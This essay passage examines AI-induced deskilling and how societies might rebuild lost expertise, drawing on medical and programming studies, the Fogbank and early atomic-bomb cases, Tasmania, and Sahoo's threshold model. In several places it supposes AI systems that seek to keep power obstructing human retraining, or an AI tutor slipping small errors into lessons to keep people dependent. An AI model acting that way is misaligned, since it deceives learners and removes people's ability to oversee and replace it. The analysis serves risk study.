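Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for recovery, because it would mean the doctors had become less watchful but had kept their skill.

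But there are less hopeful ways to reconcile them. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, who may never have relied on it and so would not have lost skills. The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Its margin of error for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

Other evidence leans towards skills surviving. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held up after AI arrived. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". However, the doctors might have improved over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Outside medicine, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents whose AI assistant sometimes broke down.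 During outages, the agents still resolved problems faster than they had before they got the assistant, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the effects of AI on doctors' reasoning and concluded that the evidence of harm from reliance "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are". That conclusion seems fair, and the Norwegian trial, which isn't among the nine studies he appraised, adds support for it.

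The people in these studies also kept doing their jobs. The doctors still steered the instrument and looked at the screen, and the agents still wrote to customers. None of the studies tested full automation, under which experts would go years without doing this work.

### People who never learn in the first place

Relying on AI may harm learners more than experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

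The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill people would need most to check an AI system's work or take over that work.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only to explain concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more curious. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, so it can't show how years of assisted work would affect people's skills.

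Other programming experiments have had similar results. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes one by Martin-Lopez and colleagues with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. Most employers would accept that small loss of understanding for such a large gain in output.

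*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that when earlier technologies made skills obsolete, societies recovered because people learned new ones. If AI interferes with learning itself, it weakens this usual means of recovery. Fan doesn't claim that this is happening on a large scale, and nobody can tell from present data, because records of AI use show which tasks people do with it but not whether they could do them alone.

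If a profession stopped training new people, the loss of expertise would also be hard to notice. Suppose its members are spread evenly over a 40-year career. Ten years after training stops, the profession still has three-quarters of its experts. It has half after 20 years and none after 40. If AI is taking over the work at the same time, there will seem to be too many experts for most of those 40 years.

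### How lost capabilities came back

The United States once forgot how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarines. A plant in Tennessee made the material until 1989. When the government decided around 2000 to refurbish the warheads, it needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

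Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the product wasn't good enough. *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told anyone. Production succeeded in 2008, after $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year.

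For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed nuclear weapons designers and found that the work depended on judgement people acquire by doing it alongside someone experienced. They concluded that if one generation stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even if it had the earlier generation's documents.

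Their historical evidence includes the countries that built atomic bombs after the United States. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union had a spy's detailed description of that bomb but still took four years after the war to test a copy. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and took until 1952. Missing unwritten knowledge explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce plutonium. But both succeeded, which suggests that losing know-how delays a technology by years and doesn't make it permanently unattainable.

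A much longer-lasting loss of skills may have happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that the island's few thousand inhabitants gradually lost complex technologies, including bone tools and fishing equipment, because there were too few people to pass on difficult skills reliably.

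In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than their model, by an amount *α*, but luck and experiment make the results vary, by an amount *β*, and a few do better. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With *N* learners, the average change in skill per generation is

change = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

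Skill therefore declines if *N* falls below e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is eight times *β*, the community needs about 1,700 learners to maintain the skill. For a harder skill, with *α* nine times *β*, it needs about 4,600. On this model, a profession that AI had reduced to a few hundred trainees could lose its hardest skills while keeping the easier ones.

Critics reject both the Tasmanian example and the general claim. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read, 2006) argues that the islanders' simpler tools suited the way they got their food, so they may have dropped the others because they did not need them. *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) argues that neither the models nor the archaeological record supports a strong effect of population size. The model also assumes that people learn only by copying one another, so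 it poorly describes a society with books, schools and laboratories.

The cases differ mainly in what people had to work with:

| Case | What people had | What a society dependent on AI might lack |
|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Money, incomplete records, a working weapons industry, and old warheads that stayed in service meanwhile | Essential services that keep running during the rebuilding |
| The Soviet and British bombs | Stolen designs or experienced staff, state funding, and proof that a bomb was possible | Living experts, and a government free to pay for the effort |
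| Tasmania, if Henrich is right | No writing and no contact with outsiders | Outside help, if every country depends on AI |

Fogbank is the most encouraging case but also the easiest. Engineers were replacing one material in an industry that otherwise worked, and their failures didn't disrupt the food supply. Outside help could be the scarcest resource for a society that depends on AI. In the past, a country that lost a skill could usually hire people from somewhere that had kept it, but if AI is cheaper than human workers everywhere, every country may lose the same skills within a few decades of each other.

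### Three months of reserves and five years of training

Suppose a country's AI systems stopped suddenly, its stocks of food, fuel and medicine would last three months, and training people to do the systems' work would take five years. The stocks would run out four years and nine months before the first trainees qualified. The country would need stocks 20 times as large to survive until then.

A phased withdrawal avoids this. The AI systems keep running while people train and take over one function at a time, so the country doesn't have to draw on its stocks. The time this takes then depends largely on how many experts are left to teach. Suppose the country needs 10,000 qualified people. If each expert can train four others during the five years, and graduates then also teach, the number of experts grows fivefold every five years.

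| Experts left at the start | Time until there are at least 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 500 | 10 years |
| 50 | 20 years |
| 5 | 25 years |
| 0 | Never, by this method |

Losing nine-tenths of the experts in a field is much less serious than losing all of them. A country with only five experts left can still recover the skill within a generation, if those five are willing to teach and together know everything that people need to learn. Once the last experts die, people have to work from records or start again, as the Fogbank engineers partly did.

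The plan works only if the AI systems keep everyone supplied for those ten or twenty years, so the dominant side has to permit it. A ruler who sees 10,000 people learning to run the power stations by hand will understand that they could threaten the ruler's control. The ruler could stop the training without arresting anyone, by giving the teachers other jobs. AI systems that were trying to keep power would have the same reason to interfere.

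Competition would discourage companies from paying to train people in lost skills, even though automated institutions that nobody steers wouldn't forbid it. Trainees need five years of wages before they can replace any machines, and even then they would probably be slower and more expensive.

### A threshold below which nobody rebuilds

Sahoo builds this reluctance into a model of human institutions' capacity to question and change what AI recommends. Each year, that capacity shrinks by up to 8%, depending on the share of decisions people delegate to AI, and by another 9% if they don't use it. As it shrinks, people delegate more. If they delegated every decision and never practised, capacity would fall by 17% a year and halve in less than four years.

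Sahoo argues that once capacity falls below some threshold, restoring it would take so much investment that institutions would always prefer to spend the money on AI. In the simulations, capacity reaches that threshold after 15 to 20 years. Mitigations such as a formal right to challenge AI decisions postpone this to 25 to 35 years, although a graph in the same paper shows a delay of only about seven years, from year 18 to year 25.

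These figures come from parameters that Sahoo assumed in a single-author workshop paper, so they are not forecasts. Reasonable-sounding alternatives in the same paper move the date anywhere from 8 to 50 years. Sahoo chose the parameters after reading research on how organisations forget, but they match that research only loosely. For instance, the paper converts a monthly loss of 5% to 15% into 8% to 12% a year, although a 5% monthly loss compounds to 46% a year. One of the works it cites for the decay of unpractised skills, *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, is about a different subject.

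A more basic problem is that capacity can only fall or stay level in the model's equation, so steady delegation will eventually take it below any threshold. The equation therefore guarantees the same endpoint for every set of parameters, but Sahoo treats this consistency as a sign that the result is robust.

Even a little rebuilding would keep capacity from falling to zero. If people restored 5% of the missing capacity each year, with the same 17% annual loss, capacity would settle at 23% of its original level. If they restored 17%, it would settle at half. Whether people end up below the threshold would depend on how much they rebuild and where the threshold lies, and nobody has measured either.

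The idea of a threshold holds up against these objections because it depends on how difficult and damaging reversal would be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account, which it calls entanglement. AI systems take over more decisions, and infrastructure and markets adapt to them until people can't remove them without risking an economic collapse. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take charge again. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which a society could in principle shut down but in practice never does. Countries would also be unable to remove AI from their defences without exposing themselves to rivals.

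Entanglement is mainly a loss of organisations and equipment. A city's traffic system might take instructions from its power system, which responds to prices that a trading system sets every second. Even if the city still had many people who understood traffic, power and finance, replacing any one of these systems with people could disrupt the others. People would have to replace all three together, or first rebuild the systems so that they could run separately.

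The threshold also explains how recovery could fail without any technical obstacle. A society might know how to train its 10,000 people and still never do it, because it would have to pay now for a benefit that comes decades later. Sahoo's evidence for this is weak. The paper reports that US spending on "prevention" fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. It describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was about $2.7 trillion. The fact that spending stayed low also doesn't show that the government couldn't have raised it.

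### Teachers, records and drills

AI could also speed up recovery. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who used the assistant to understand the code learned far more than those who used it to avoid the work, so the same tool can help or hinder learning. An AI tutor would relieve the shortage of human teachers. If it allowed each of the 500 experts in the example to train 19 people instead of four, the country would have its 10,000 experts after five years instead of ten.

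This help has limits. Trainees who learn everything from an AI system can't easily tell whether it has left something out, so an AI acting to keep them dependent could include small errors in what it taught. A model that people had stored earlier and could run on their own computers would be safer, even if it were years out of date. An AI tutor also can't teach knowledge that nobody has recorded. An AI might have found the missing impurity in Fogbank faster than the engineers did, but it would have needed samples and a laboratory.

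Records are easy to keep, but people can easily overestimate their usefulness. Readers must already know a good deal to follow written instructions, which describe the equipment of their time. If AI systems later redesign the power grid, people won't be able to learn how to run it from manuals for the old one, and humans may never have read the AI's own documentation. Asking people to operate part of the system using only the documents would show whether the records are useful.

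Fallback systems can make even a sudden stop survivable. If people can supply a share *s* of normal needs without AI, a three-month reserve only has to cover the rest, so it lasts 3/(1 − *s*) months. To get through five years of training, people would have to supply 95% of normal needs. But if they ration consumption to 70% of normal, the reserve only has to cover the gap between that and what they can supply, so supplying 65% is enough. A society with rationing plans and a crude manual fallback might therefore survive a stop that would be fatal to one that tried to maintain normal consumption.

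The fallback doesn't have to reproduce the modern economy. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that recovery from a civilisational collapse depends on whether enough capacity remains for a viable future, which may not include today's institutions and technologies. A hospital that can deliver babies and treat infections without AI has a useful fallback, even if it can't provide the newest cancer therapies.

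People lose fallback skills too unless they practise them. Airlines have dealt with this for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to handle the controls was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. A drill that only checks whether staff can still operate the equipment could therefore miss the skills that fade most.

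Institutions sometimes restore a fallback after dropping it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it pointless. It brought the training back in 2015 because enemies might disrupt the satellites. The recovery was easy because the textbooks existed and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

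Drills cost money, so they face the same competitive pressure as training. An organisation that ran without AI one day in fifty would lose up to 2% of its output. Sahoo proposes protecting such deliberate inefficiency with budgets that only a supermajority could cut. A law requiring every company in an industry to hold the same drills would also help, since no company would fall behind the others by complying, though foreign competitors might still gain.

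Drills have an innocent purpose, unlike a plan to take back political power. Hospitals need to keep working through power cuts and cyberattacks under any government, so even a dictator might want them to practise. Drills are therefore one of the few preparations people might be able to continue after losing political power, at least until the ruler came to fear the staff more than the outages.

### Does dependence need someone to enforce it?

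Dependence on AI probably wouldn't make a loss of power permanent if AI systems keep everyone supplied, people want to rebuild, and nobody obstructs them. Recovering Fogbank took most of a decade, and in the example, a country with only five experts left needs 25 years. Those are long waits by political standards, but they come nowhere near making the loss practically irreversible. Tasmania might be an exception, but its people had no writing and, if the critics are right, may not have wanted the lost tools back.

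People could also regain power without giving up AI. They already depend on electricity without being ruled by power companies, partly because governments can regulate or replace a company that abuses its position. To replace the dominant side's AI with systems they trusted, people would need enough experts to judge whether the new systems were trustworthy, and equipment that could work with those systems. This would be much easier than finding 10,000 engineers who could do the work by hand, so the dominant side would have more reason to prevent it.

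Dependence alone can still sometimes make disempowerment irreversible. If the AI that feeds everyone is also becoming more dangerous every month, people can't leave it running for the ten years they need to rebuild their skills, and a sudden stop would starve them. AI could also build an economy too large for people to run, however well trained they were. If farms run by AI fed ten billion people and farms run by humans could feed only six billion, restoring every lost skill would still leave four billion without food. Replacing the AI with another might solve both problems, but only if a trustworthy replacement existed.

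Outside these cases, dependence makes disempowerment irreversible only if something else also blocks rebuilding, such as a ruler who closes the training schools or competition that bankrupts anyone who opens one. Dependence mainly gives such obstacles more time to take effect, because a rebuilding programme has to avoid interference for years, rather than the days or weeks a quick attempt to regain power would take. If the dominant side had an independent 10% chance each year of shutting the programme down, a country with 500 experts would have a 35% chance of completing the ten years it needs. With 50 experts, it would need twenty years and have a 12% chance of completing them.
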